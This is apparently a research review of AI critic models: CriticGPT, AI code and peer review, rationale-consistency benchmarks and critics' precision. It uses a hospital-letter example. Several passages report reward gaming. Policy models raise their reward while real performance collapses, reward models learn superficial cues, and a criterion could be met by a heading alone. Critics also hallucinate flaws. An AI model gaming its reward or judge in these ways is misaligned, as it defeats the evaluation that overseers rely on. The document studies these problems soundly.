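The table shows how often raters preferred one source of critiques to another. Raters did not know who or what had written each critique.

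| Code under review | Preferred critiques | Compared with | Preference rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs | CriticGPT | Human reviewers | Over 80% |
| Natural bugs | CriticGPT | Human reviewers | 62.8% |
| Natural bugs | CriticGPT | ChatGPT | 62.7% |
| Natural bugs | Human reviewers with CriticGPT | Human reviewers alone | 60.4% |

The paper's abstract uses the often-quoted figure of 63 per cent to compare CriticGPT with people, but OpenAI's public announcement, *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), uses it to compare CriticGPT with ChatGPT.

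CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the human reviewers did. These catch rates, which the paper plots without giving the numbers, measure the ability to find flaws more directly than preferences between critiques do. Since ChatGPT had no special training as a critic, it seems that any capable model would have some of this advantage over paid reviewers.

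The natural bugs are a weaker test of what people miss. They came from answers that a contractor had already marked down with a clear explanation, so at least one person had found each bug. McAleese and colleagues report that these bugs were easier to catch and less severe than the planted ones.

Their audit of ChatGPT's training data is more direct evidence. They ran CriticGPT, without the search, on a large number of mostly non-code answers that a human annotator had rated "flawless". Where the critic reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24 per cent of these cases, the reviewer said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second annotator gave "flawless" answers similarly low ratings only 6 per cent of the time.

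This is good evidence that annotators had passed many flawed answers and that a critic can help find them. But the 24 per cent is a share of the answers the critic had picked out, while the 6 per cent seems to be a share of "flawless" answers in general. The difference could come partly from the critic picking out worse answers, partly from its critiques showing reviewers real flaws and partly from the critiques convincing reviewers of false ones. OpenAI acknowledges that trainers sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing hallucinated flaws. A cleaner comparison would give second reviewers the same picked-out answers without the critiques. The paper also doesn't break the problems down by type, so it is unclear whether any were failures of value, such as a cold tone, or all were mistakes of fact.

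### What the extra catches cost

CriticGPT raised many more nitpicks and hallucinated flaws than people did, though fewer than ChatGPT. In one published sample, a user asks for a function that opens files only if they are inside a directory called "/safedir". The code checks whether the file's path begins with "/safedir", and CriticGPT correctly flags that a directory with a similar name would pass this check. It also makes a poor criticism, that the function opens files only for reading, although the user hadn't asked for write access.

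Critiques with more claims catch more bugs but also contain more spurious objections. McAleese and colleagues varied the length bonus $\lambda$ to produce critiques ranging from short and cautious to long and thorough. They say they don't know which balance between catching bugs and avoiding spurious objections is best for training a model.

Teams of people and CriticGPT achieved a better tradeoff between thoroughness and spurious objections than CriticGPT alone. In these trials, contractors started from CriticGPT's critique and could change it. The resulting critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer spurious objections, though still more than critiques people wrote unaided. Contractors deleted comments more often than they added them, so they contributed mostly by rejecting objections. The hospital could copy this by having reviewers cross out items on a critic's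 list, which should take much less time than writing explanations. This would only work for objections that the reviewer knows enough to judge.

On very hard problems the critics didn't help. In one experiment, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a competitive programming problem was correct, without running any code. An early critic's comments made no significant difference to their accuracy. The team had sampled many solutions to get pairs this difficult but sampled only one critique of each, and the critics couldn't spot the bugs.

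### Why people missed the bugs

McAleese and colleagues give three reasons for the contractors' poor performance, in order of importance: the contractors wrote shorter reviews than the models, they sometimes lacked knowledge of the field, and some of the planted bugs were very hard to find.

Human reviewers list fewer flaws partly because they put less effort into writing, so a short review may leave out flaws the reviewer noticed. The hospital's reviewer, for example, wrote only "It breaks the news brutally." By CriticGPT's standards this is a poor review, because it ignores everything else that might be wrong with the letter. But it explains the rejection better than a longer review would, because it names only the flaw that mattered. The CriticGPT experiments reward thoroughness, which is right for finding bugs but doesn't help much in identifying why a reviewer rejected an output.

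A planted bug also differs from an unstated value because raters know in advance what a critique should find. They agreed well on whether a critique had caught the bug, but less well on whether it was comprehensive or contained a nitpick. When the code had no known bug, they often disagreed about which of two critiques was better. Critics trained only on comparisons of this kind also did much worse in automated tests. For the blunt letter, the hospital would not know what a critique should find until a reviewer complained.

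People can only plant flaws they already recognize as flaws, so planted flaws can't test whether a critic notices a kind of problem nobody has identified yet. The hospital could reasonably test a critic for tact by deleting the sentence that prepares the patient from the gentle letter and seeing whether the critic notices. But it could only think of that test after learning that patients want to be prepared.

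Training a critic on planted flaws may make it worse at noticing other kinds. McAleese and colleagues found that CriticGPT, when used without the search, had learned to omit many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. If the hospital trained a critic on letters with wrong doses and missing appointments, the critic might mention tone less often than before.

Most of these catches also wouldn't reveal a dimension missing from the hospital's objective. If a critic finds a wrong dose in a letter, the objective already has a dimension for accuracy, and the grader has scored the letter too high on it. The catch is still valuable, and the hospital should correct the score.

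Saunders and colleagues saw a related problem with subjective tasks. If people's preferences differ, every answer may be open to some objection, and critiques may not make sense as a training signal. But they also suggest that a person could look through a critic's list of objections and rank the ones they care about, without having to think of them all. People would still decide what matters, and the critic would only need to include the right objection somewhere in its list.

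### Models and people reviewing the same code

Later trials have mostly compared models with people in code review, where programmers examine each other's changes before accepting them. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) ran a controlled experiment in which 29 professional developers wrote 72 reviews of small programs. The researchers had planted 48 issues across 12 programs, ranging from logic bugs to duplicated code. Some reviews started from scratch, some from a ChatGPT review, and others from a review that listed exactly the planted issues. The researchers had written this third kind themselves but told the developers it was automatically generated.

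In the study by Tufano and colleagues, developers kept 89 per cent of the issues that ChatGPT raised. They found more low-severity issues than unaided developers did, but no more high-severity ones. They mostly looked at the parts of the program that the automatic review mentioned, while unaided developers varied a good deal in where they looked. Even a perfect list of issues didn't save time, because developers had to check each item. The study used a small group and short programs, but it suggests that reading a critique first can narrow what a reviewer looks at. A hospital reviewer who starts with a critique about word choice may then explain a rejection in terms of word choice.

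Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (2026), in *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review*, found little overlap between what human reviewers and ChatGPT-4 Turbo objected to in real projects. They collected 447 comments in which human reviewers had asked for an improvement, and had ChatGPT review the same files. ChatGPT made 1,290 comments but identified only 10 per cent of the improvements that people had asked for. It was no more likely to identify one type of improvement than another.

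The researchers then inspected a sample of the 1,189 comments that matched nothing a person had written, and judged about 40 per cent of them meaningful. If that rate holds for the rest, ChatGPT raised roughly 475 worthwhile points that the reviewers hadn't mentioned, about as many as the reviewers had raised themselves, along with some 700 that weren't worthwhile. It also missed nine-tenths of what the reviewers found. Reviewers may have noticed some of the 475 points and thought them too small to mention, since the researchers counted a comment as meaningful if developers ought at least to consider it.

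ChatGPT-4 Turbo is an old model, and it read one file at a time. Crupi and colleagues found that showing it more of the change further lowered its overlap with human reviewers. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), by a later team at OpenAI, describes CriticGPT as unsuitable for practical use. The team gave GPT-5 access to the whole project and let it run code, and it found more critical issues with fewer false alarms. The 10 per cent figure may therefore understate the overlap for current tools. Trębacz and colleagues note that their tests scored the reviewer on issues people had already identified, so a person still has to check whether any new issue it raises is right.

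We can also judge an objection by whether people act on it. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that developers adopted 16.6 per cent of the code suggestions made by AI agents and 56.5 per cent of those made by human reviewers. The adopted AI suggestions were also associated with larger increases in the size and complexity of the code. Low adoption doesn't prove that a suggestion was wrong, since developers may find it easier to ignore a machine than a colleague. Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI tuned their AI reviewer to raise few but solid objections, and developers changed their code after 52.7 per cent of its comments. However, OpenAI was measuring its own tool, and changing the code after a comment is a looser standard than adopting a suggestion.

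People and models also comment on different things. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, more than 95 per cent of the agents' comments concerned defects or improvements to the code. Human reviewers commented on those too, but also asked questions to understand a change, discussed how to test it and passed on knowledge to colleagues. Many of the flaws in these studies are partly matters of judgement. For example, whether anyone should fix a duplicated block of code depends on how long the project will last and who has to maintain it. The people on the project usually know this, but a model that sees only the code has to guess. In a trial at the company WirelessCar, *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) found that developers generally preferred a tool that reviewed the code up front to one that answered on demand, but this depended on how well they knew the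 code and how serious the change was.

### An AI review for every conference paper

The AAAI conference, a large meeting for AI research, tried model-written reviews on a much larger scale. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that all 22,977 papers that reached full review for the 2026 conference received one clearly labelled AI review and at least two human reviews. GPT-5 examined each paper in stages, with tools for running code and searching the literature, then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. Each AI review cost less than a dollar and gave no score or recommendation.

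Authors and committee members then rated individual human and AI reviews on a scale from −2 to 2, in 5,834 responses. AI reviews scored 0.67 points higher than human reviews on identifying technical errors and 0.61 higher on raising points the respondent had not considered. Respondents rated them worse for overemphasising minor issues (by 0.38 points), making technical errors of their own (0.22) and giving wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11).

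These figures are less reliable than one might expect from the number of responses. Respondents chose whether to take part and knew which reviews were by AI. Committee members supplied about 71 per cent of the ratings of AI reviews, while authors supplied about 65 per cent of the ratings of human reviews. The overall averages therefore partly compare committee members with authors, who were rating reviews of their own papers. Biswas and colleagues also analysed the two groups separately and found larger differences between AI and human reviews in the authors' ratings.

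In the survey, 46.6 per cent of the committee members who answered agreed that the AI review found concerns a human reviewer would have had difficulty catching, and 21.3 per cent disagreed. But 49.4 per cent agreed that it overlooked points a human would probably have caught, and 14.0 per cent disagreed. Authors split almost evenly on whether the AI review raised important points that the human reviews had left out.

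In the written comments, respondents complained most often that AI reviews judged a paper's novelty, significance and impact poorly. They also complained of nitpicking, excessive length and factual errors in the reviews. They did credit the reviews with finding mistakes in proofs. Such mistakes are matters of fact, whereas significance is closer to a value because it depends on what researchers in a field think worth knowing. One author wrote that the AI review raised nearly all the necessary concerns but tended to list issues exhaustively without judging which ones most affected the paper's contribution.

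Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on planted flaws. A language model inserted 783 flaws, one at a time, into 120 papers from the previous year's conference, and another model judged whether each review caught the flaw. The table gives the percentage of flaws caught by a single prompt and by the full system.

| Kind of planted flaw | Single prompt | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 61.1 | 76.4 |
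| Evaluations | 51.6 | 75.5 |
| Story | 35.3 | 67.3 |
| Presentation | 41.6 | 56.7 |
| Significance | 26.0 | 44.8 |

Both versions caught errors of correctness most often and flaws of significance least often. The stage dedicated to significance caught 53 per cent of those flaws, but the final review omitted some of the flaws it caught. No people reviewed these altered papers, so human reviewers might also have struggled to find the same flaws. Still, the order fits the survey comments and suggests that a critic can detect a flaw and then omit it when selecting what to report.

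A real flaw that a reviewer had missed may also leave the verdict unchanged. Only 13.8 per cent of the committee members who answered said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, and 55.6 per cent said it hadn't. Some may just have been reluctant to revise their opinions. But if the hospital's reviewers learn of a new flaw in a letter and still judge the letter as before, the hospital has little reason to add a dimension for it.

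## Do critic models give the reasons that people have?

A critic can find many real flaws in a letter and still miss the one that made reviewers reject it. Researchers have tested for this by comparing the reasons models give for preferring one output with people's reasons for the same choice. The best models tested in early 2026 recovered only about 40 per cent of people's reasons, and some models recovered far fewer even though they predicted people's verdicts about equally well. These results are the most direct evidence against using critics as substitutes, but they are hard to interpret because one person might not recover many more of another person's reasons, and people are sometimes wrong about why they chose something.

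### Matching a model's reasons with people's

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues measured rationale consistency, the share of people's reasons that a model also gives. They took 1,000 pairs of responses from *HelpSteer3*, where several people had explained why they preferred one response. GPT-5 turned the comments on each pair into one list of separate reasons, merging duplicates and removing vague, subjective or conflicting comments. The researchers kept only lists of three to seven reasons (4.4 on average) and checked 93 cases by hand against the original comments.

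Each model under test read a pair, listed five reasons in order of importance and picked a winner. Another model then scored each human reason from 0 (missed, contradicted or mentioned only in general terms) to 1 (fully matched). Each of the tested model's reasons could match only one human reason, so a sweeping complaint couldn't earn credit for several specific ones. Let $|R_k|$ be the number of human reasons for pair $k$, and $S_k$ the highest total score that any one-to-one matching gives. Rationale consistency over $N$ pairs is then

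$$\mathrm{RC}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{S_k}{|R_k|}$$

For example, people had three reasons for disliking a piece of fan fiction, one of which was that a dragon shared its name with an established character. Gemini 2.0 Flash's critique mentioned the dragon without identifying what was wrong with it, and otherwise made general remarks about a "better plot". The critique received 0.25 points for mentioning the dragon and none for the other two reasons, for a score of 0.25 out of 3, or 8.3 per cent.

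The draft advertisements mentioned earlier come from the same benchmark. A user asked for advertisements for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100 and the message that playing in advance relieves stress. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both preferred the second set, as the human expert did, but their reasons differed.

| Human reason | o3-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| The first set leaves out the name "Tips" | Missed | Found |
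| The first set uses hashtags, which don't suit advertisements | Missed | Missed |
| The first set breaks the 100-character limit | Missed | Found |
| The second set leaves out the idea of playing in advance | Missed | Found |
| Score | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

o3-mini did mention the limit. It praised the second set for its heading, "Under 100 Characters", and criticised the first for not referring to the limit, but it didn't check the length of either. If a developer turned that reason into a criterion, a model could satisfy it by putting the same heading above an advertisement of any length.

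The best of 19 models scored only about 0.4 on reasons. o3-mini scored almost 50 per cent lower than o3, although the two predicted people's verdicts about equally well. Gemini 3 Flash likewise predicted verdicts as well as Gemini 3 Pro but scored substantially lower on reasons. These results don't seem to depend much on which model did the matching, since a stronger one gave nearly identical scores. The ranking of models was also similar on 207 pairs of creative writing that other people annotated.

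Wang, Liu and colleagues conclude that language models are not yet reliable substitutes for people in this role. They tested models from the year before the paper, and the stronger ones generally did better, so newer models may score higher.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Because a model has only two answers to choose from, it can pick the right one for bad reasons. Wang, Wang and colleagues, who developed the RM-NLHF training method, contrasted this task with mathematics problems, where a wrong method rarely leads to the right answer. On *HelpSteer3* pairs, they found that the model's critique was too unlike the human one in 26 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, 34 per cent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44 per cent of those from a small generative reward model.

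In one of their examples, two answers explain the causes of the French Revolution. The model rated both as factually correct and chose the first for its structure. The human reviewer judged the second historically inaccurate, partly because it blames the revolution mainly on the king's weakness. Both critiques favour the first answer, but the hospital would learn to reward structure from the model's critique and accuracy from the human one.

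The hospital could try using another model to filter out bad critiques. Wang, Wang and colleagues tested this on 49 critiques that they had labelled as correct or incorrect. When Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the critiques directly, it agreed with the labels 73 per cent of the time. When it compared each critique's main points with those of a human critique, agreement rose to 92 per cent. For the cheaper model GPT-5-mini, agreement rose from 49 to 86 per cent. The sample is small, but the gap is large enough to suggest that human explanations contain information that a checking model can't easily supply itself.

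Training a generative reward model only on people's verdicts can make its reasons worse. When Wang, Liu and colleagues trained a Qwen model this way, its rationale consistency fell from 25 to 21 per cent. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18 to 62 per cent. Their explanation is that checking details takes effort and earns little extra reward, since the model can often guess the winner from superficial cues.

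They then multiplied the reward for the right verdict by a score for the model's reasons, as in RightDiff's training. The score was higher when the reasons that matched the reviewer's came early in the list. If a reviewer's only reason for rejecting the blunt letter was that it breaks the news brutally, a critic would score 1 for listing this first and 1/3 for listing it third. Training with this combined reward raised rationale consistency to 37 per cent.

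The training reasons also came from *HelpSteer3*, which makes that result less impressive. On the creative writing pairs, where other people supplied the reasons, consistency rose only from 23.9 to 25.3 per cent. The model seems to have learned mostly what one group of annotators tends to mention on one range of tasks. But rewarding verdicts alone, as is usual, lowered the creative writing figure to 16.8 per cent, so the combined reward still worked much better.

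RM-NLHF also rewards critiques that resemble human ones, and reduces the number of human explanations needed. A second model learns from a labelled subset to predict how closely a critique would match a human one, and is then used on pairs without human explanations. Wang, Wang and colleagues report results comparable to using human critiques for every pair, though they caution that this may not hold for unfamiliar kinds of data. The hospital would therefore still need human explanations, but perhaps for only some of its letters.

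Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, asked whether bad reasons matter if the verdicts are right. They took two reward models that picked the right winner on *HelpSteer3* in 74.1 and 74.7 per cent of cases. The first gave unsound reasons for 40 per cent of its correct verdicts, and the second for 59 per cent. When they trained the same language model against each reward model, the reward rose steadily in both runs, but the language model's performance on other tests improved with the first and collapsed with the second.

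The two reward models differ in other ways, so this comparison alone doesn't show that the reasons caused the collapse. However, across a handful of reward models, the quality of the models they trained correlated at 0.95 with the share of cases where the reward model gave both the right verdict and sound reasons, and at 0.37 with verdict accuracy alone. Correlations from so few models are imprecise, but these fit the idea that a model in training learns to exploit whatever its judge responds to.

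Estimates of how common unsound reasons are depend heavily on the method. Lai and colleagues found them in 5.6 to 59 per cent of correct verdicts on *HelpSteer3*, depending on the reward model. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest figure, but it had also merged the human comments into the reference explanations and judged whether each model's reasons matched them, so its low score is weak evidence that it reasons as people do. On the two other datasets, it had written the reference explanations itself, given only the correct verdict. Gemini 2.5 Pro had unsound reasons in 12 per cent of correct verdicts by Lai and colleagues' method and in 26 per cent by the RM-NLHF method.

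These figures also look much better than a rationale consistency of 0.4, probably mainly because *R-Align* checks whether a critique names the decisive reasons, while a full score on rationale consistency requires finding every reason on the list. The hospital mainly needs the decisive reason, so *R-Align*'s measure suits it better. But that measure depends on a judgment about which reasons were decisive, and in *R-Align* a model made that judgment.

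### What a score of 0.4 leaves out

Rationale consistency doesn't penalise a critic for bad objections. The hospital's critic scores 1 out of 1 because it found the reviewer's only reason for rejecting the blunt letter. But it also made the false objection about the appointment date and the trivial one about "commence", so the hospital would get two spurious dimensions despite the perfect score.

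An alternative is precision, the share of the critic's objections that match a human reason, which here would be one in three. Suppose the critic had also noticed that two drugs in the letter interact, which the reviewer didn't know. Under precision, this objection would count as an error, just like the false one about the date. Neither measure separates unfounded objections from real flaws that people missed, so somebody has to check each unmatched objection.

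In one published example, a user claims that "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted being hypnotised by Margaret Thatcher, and one response assumes that the user means Geoffrey Howe. GPT-5 gave all three of the human reasons for marking that response down. It also objected to the switch to Howe and mentioned Douglas Hurd. This objection was a good one, because a minister called Douglas Hurd did serve under Thatcher, but it matched nothing on the list of human reasons. One human reviewer had pointed out that the man's real first name was Douglas, but the model that prepared the list removed this remark because it didn't count as a criticism of either response.

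Removing subjective comments is a more serious problem for the hospital. Wang, Liu and colleagues wanted reasons that someone could check against the text, so they told GPT-5 to keep only specific problems. This could easily have removed complaints about coldness, as could the rewriting of explanations used to test RightDiff. The score of 0.4 therefore mostly measures how well models recover the more concrete reasons. It is unclear whether they do better or worse on less concrete ones.

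### How far two people would agree

Two careful reviewers working separately wouldn't list the same reasons either, so to interpret the figure of 0.4, we would need to know how one person scores against the others on the same task. The main results of *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* don't include this comparison. It matters because each human list combines several people's comments, while each model answers alone.

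The paper prints individual reviewers' comments for two of its examples, which allows a rough count. In the Thatcher example, the combined list has three reasons, and the three reviewers raised about one, two and one of them. In an example about the television series *Continuum*, the list has four reasons, and they raised two, one and one. The average reviewer raised 39 per cent of the reasons, about the same share as the best models recovered.

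Two examples can't establish a human benchmark, and the count could mislead in either direction. Including the reviewers' own comments in the combined list raises their scores. But the researchers asked only the models for five reasons, which lowers the reviewers' scores. Still, the count shows that 0.4 doesn't necessarily mean that models reason very differently from people. It could partly be because any one person mentions only some of the reasons a group would.

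This would also help explain why RightDiff did so much better on pairs where the annotators agreed, since people who agree on the verdict are more likely to share the main reason for it.

*Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (Ghiasvand, Amirizaniani and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger comparison, using 1,227 posts from an online forum where photographers ask for feedback. Each photograph had three human critiques. The researchers had nine models critique the same photographs, then measured how closely each model's critique resembled the human ones and how closely each human critique resembled the other two.

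On a measure of shared word sequences, the human critiques scored 0.147 against each other, and the models' critiques scored between 0.128 and 0.147 against the human ones. On a stricter measure of similar wording, the human critiques were closer to each other (0.114) than any model's critiques were to them (at most 0.103). On a looser measure of similar topics, every model's critiques were closer to the human critiques than the human critiques were to each other. Ghiasvand and colleagues warn that the score between human critiques isn't an upper limit for models, since a long and thorough critique can resemble several short ones without being much like any of them.

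They tested the measure of similar topics by giving the models the right title and description but the wrong photograph, or no photograph. If a model's critique depends on the photograph, its similarity to the human critiques should fall sharply. The table shows the results for two of the strongest models on 500 posts.

| Model | Right photograph | Wrong photograph | No photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
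| GPT-5.5 | 0.651 | 0.541 | 0.579 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.634 | 0.527 | 0.541 |

Seeing the right photograph raised the average model's similarity to the human critiques by only about 0.03 compared with seeing no photograph. The human critiques scored 0.514 against each other, and GPT-5.5 scored higher than that against them even without seeing the photograph. Much of the similarity must come from the photographer's description and from a general style of critique that suits almost any picture.

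The hospital could run the same control on its critic by giving it only the doctor's instructions, or a letter to a different patient. If the critic's output still includes complaints about word choice and tone, those complaints are weak evidence about the blunt letter.

Two people and four judge models also read pairs of critiques, one written by a person and one by a model, and rated how similar they were in substance from 1 to 5. Average ratings ranged from 1.8 to 2.6, where 2 means roughly "mostly different". But the two people gave the same rating to only 32 per cent of pairs, so even judging whether two critiques make the same point is difficult. Rating pairs of human critiques on the same scale would show how much of the difference is specific to models.

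The clearest difference was in what people chose to leave out. Only 48 per cent of the human critiques mentioned composition and 11 per cent mentioned mood, compared with 99 and 64 per cent of GPT-5.5's. Limiting models to 30–60 words, about the length of a human critique, reduced this difference but didn't remove it. Gemma 4, for example, still mentioned composition in 94 per cent of its short critiques and mood in 41 per cent. (The keyword search behind these figures missed some of what people wrote, so the real gap is smaller.)

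The judge models often found the thorough critiques more useful than the selective ones, and all four preferred GPT-5.5's critiques to the human ones in 85 to 99 per cent of pairs. A photographer who wants ideas may reasonably agree. But as with CriticGPT, thoroughness doesn't help the hospital find out which flaw led a person to reject the letter.

### Do people know their own reasons?

Human explanations are an imperfect standard for judging a model's. People are often wrong about why they chose something, as the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977. In one of their experiments, shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row and tended to choose the pair furthest to the right. When asked why, they pointed to qualities of the stockings, and nearly all denied that position had influenced them.

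Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their choices from general beliefs about why people choose things, and that an outsider with the same beliefs would give the same explanation. This seriously challenges the case for human explanations. If the hospital's reviewer is only making a plausible guess about why they rejected the output, a language model that has read many such explanations might guess just as well.

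In a 2005 study of choice blindness, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people two photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. They then secretly swapped the photographs and asked people to explain their choice. Most people didn't notice the swap, and many gave reasons for choosing the face they had turned down.

*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports a similar experiment with people who compared AI responses, the work that produces preference data. The researchers swapped four choices made by each of 50 online annotators, and 39 annotators noticed none of the swaps. Some annotators went on to justify the response they had rejected. An explanation collected this way could be fluent and specific but still support the wrong output.

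However, not all the explanations were invented. Some people who missed a swap gave reasons that fitted their original choice, which suggests that they remembered something of why they had made it. The test also made choices unusually hard to remember, since the text was unfamiliar and the annotators had little personal stake in it. A hospital reviewer who has just refused to send a letter, and still has it in front of them, is probably less likely to defend the opposite choice. Even so, the hospital should collect explanations at the time of the rejection, not weeks later.

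People's criteria also change as they read. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) describes a tool that helps people build automatic graders by marking a sample of model outputs themselves. In a small study of its users, the researchers noticed "criteria drift". People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading also helps them work out their criteria, and some criteria seem to depend on the particular outputs they have seen. The hospital's reviewers might never have listed "prepares the reader" as a requirement before they saw the blunt letter.

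Criteria drift means that reviewers' explanations change over time, so a critic could fail to match a reviewer's reasons on Monday and match them on Friday. It is also a reason to keep people involved. If reviewers form some of their standards by reading letters, a critic that reads the letters for them takes away their chance to form those standards.

Reviewers who have the same reasons may also weigh them differently. Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, studied reviews for ICLR 2026, a large machine learning conference, where reviewers scored each paper on contribution, soundness and presentation and also gave an overall rating. They estimated how reviewers as a group combine the three scores into a rating, then looked for reviewers who departed from this. Under a simplified model of the review process, nearly 16 per cent of decisions on papers would change if everyone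 combined the scores in the common way. So even if a critic recovered all of one reviewer's reasons, the hospital still wouldn't know how much weight other people would give them.

None of this makes a model's explanation equal to a person's. A reviewer may know no more than an outsider about what caused the rejection and still have some authority over what counts as acceptable. Suppose the reviewer rejected the blunt letter mainly because it was late in the day, and only afterwards thought of its brutal opening. If the reviewer rereads the letter and still thinks nobody should get such news without preparation, the hospital has learned something about what its letters should do, even though the reviewer was wrong about what caused the rejection.

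A critic's reason lacks that authority until people accept it, so the hospital could test whether people accept the critic's reasons rather than whether those reasons match the ones people gave. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) did roughly this with rubrics for research plans in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*. A language model wrote the criteria after reading published papers, and a second model selected the best ones. Machine learning experts then judged whether each criterion captured a necessary or essential feature of a good plan, and approved 84 per cent of them.

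That figure can't be compared directly with 0.4, since the task was different and the model had each finished paper to work from. But the two results are compatible, because people can recognise a good reason that they wouldn't have thought of. A critic may be much better at proposing reasons that people accept than at guessing the ones they would have given. Approval is also an easier test, since an expert can agree that a plan should be scalable without having rejected a plan because it wasn't.

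People who show choice blindness defend a choice they never made, and they may also approve a plausible criterion they don't hold. If the hospital asks its reviewers whether they agree with the criterion "the letter uses plain verbs", most will probably say yes. A reviewer's approval is stronger evidence that they hold the criterion if they have compared letters that meet it with letters that don't, and would reject a letter for failing it.

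## How often are a critic's objections false or trivial, and why?

People may approve almost any reasonable-sounding criterion, so the hospital needs to know how many bad objections its critic is likely to show reviewers. In tests of 2026 models on scientific papers, fewer than one in ten objections were clearly false for most systems, though the share was much higher for objections about mathematics. Trivial objections are probably the larger problem. Experts who checked one critic's objections in late 2025 found that most were true, but only about a quarter were both true and important.

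### Three kinds of bad objection

A critic's objection to the blunt letter can go wrong in three ways:

- A hallucinated flaw isn't in the letter, like the supposedly missing appointment date.
- A nitpick is in the letter but doesn't matter, like the word "commence".
- A misplaced objection names something that matters in general but not for this task. Suppose the critic complains that the letter gives no references for its medical claims. That would be a serious fault in a journal article, but patients don't expect references in a letter.

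*LemmaBench* (2026), a benchmark of research-level mathematics, contains a clear nitpick. One proof included an unjustified clause that it never used. GPT-5 wrote in its explanation that the main argument was correct and that nothing later depended on the clause, but still rejected the proof. Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 accepted it.

The hospital can identify a hallucinated flaw by rereading the letter. It can recognise a nitpick or a misplaced objection only if it already knows what patients care about, which it hoped to learn from the critic.

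### Precision and recall

Here, precision is the share of a critic's objections that are sound, whether or not a human reviewer also raised them. Recall is the share of real flaws that the critic names.

Suppose the blunt letter has four real flaws and the critic makes ten objections. Three of them name real flaws, four are hallucinated, two are nitpicks and one is misplaced. Precision is 3 out of 10, or 30 per cent, and recall is 3 out of 4, or 75 per cent. But a researcher who counted every true objection as sound, including the nitpicks and the misplaced one, would report a precision of 60 per cent.

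Running a critic repeatedly tends to raise recall and lower precision. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that lists ten issues per run and has a 10 per cent chance of finding a critical error each time. After ten runs, a person has to read about 100 issues to find one critical error.

Recall alone is a poor measure of how useful a critic is. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. But Litvak didn't measure false objections, so a critic could have scored well by objecting to everything.

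OpenAI deliberately gave up some recall for precision in the code reviewer that Trębacz and colleagues described in December 2025. They argue that developers stop using a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. If a comment has probability $p$ of being correct, its expected value is

$$p\,C_{\text{saved}}-C_{\text{check}}-(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}}$$

where $C_{\text{saved}}$ is what a correct comment saves, $C_{\text{check}}$ is the cost of checking it and $C_{\text{false}}$ is the further damage from a false alarm. Suppose these are 30, 5 and 10 minutes. The comment is then worth showing if it has more than a 37.5 per cent chance of being correct. If a false alarm costs 100 minutes, the threshold rises to about 81 per cent. The hospital is closer to this second case, because a bad objection that becomes a dimension affects the score of every later letter.

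Trębacz and colleagues add that a correct comment about style alone can have negative value, such as one pointing out a typo in a personal research notebook. They can make the reviewer more or less selective by instructing it either to report only the most critical and certain problems or to share as many findings as possible. Even with the reviewer tuned for precision, only 46 per cent of its comments on code written entirely by OpenAI's coding model led to a change, though the rest weren't necessarily wrong.

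### Papers with known errors

Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) measured both precision and recall in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, using SPOT, a benchmark of 83 scientific papers with 91 known errors. The papers' authors had acknowledged every error, and each error had led to a correction or a retraction. Models read the text and figures and listed all the errors they could find. An objection counted as correct only if it gave the location of a known error and another model judged that it described that error.

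The best model, OpenAI's o3, had a recall of 21.1 per cent and a precision of 6.1 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a recall of 10.1 per cent and a precision of 3.1 per cent.

The precision figures are probably too low, because SPOT counts any reported error that isn't on its list as false, and the list has only about 1.1 errors per paper. Son and colleagues defend this choice because experts who reviewed the models' objections to a few of the papers found only one real error missing from the list, a wrong unit. Many of the other objections came from misreading. For example, o3 flagged a contradiction in a materials paper that gave an optimal acid concentration of at most 0.016 M and then used 0.2 M. The lower figure was for the final mixture, and the higher one was for the acid before mixing.

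However, later studies suggest that unlisted errors are common. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) ran a checker based on GPT-5 on 2,500 published AI papers, and the checker reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper. A manual review of 316 of its objections confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2 per cent. If SPOT's papers contain mistakes at a similar rate, a perfect critic that listed all of them would have a measured precision of under 30 per cent.

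*Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) found the same problem in a test of models that check answers against source passages. People reviewed 25 cases in which a model seemed to have wrongly flagged an answer that avoided a planted false claim. In 22 of them, the model had found a different, real error, and none of the 25 was clearly a false alarm.

Bianchi and colleagues judged 83 per cent of their checker's 316 objections to be true, but only 27 per cent (86) to be both true and substantive, meaning that the mistake could change a result, alter its interpretation or seriously confuse a reader. Most of the rest concerned things like wrong cross-references and typos in formulas. Both percentages may be somewhat high, because a second model had already filtered the objections and the sample included only papers with at least one mistake that the checker had marked as substantive. The checker found 60 per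 cent of 90 planted errors.

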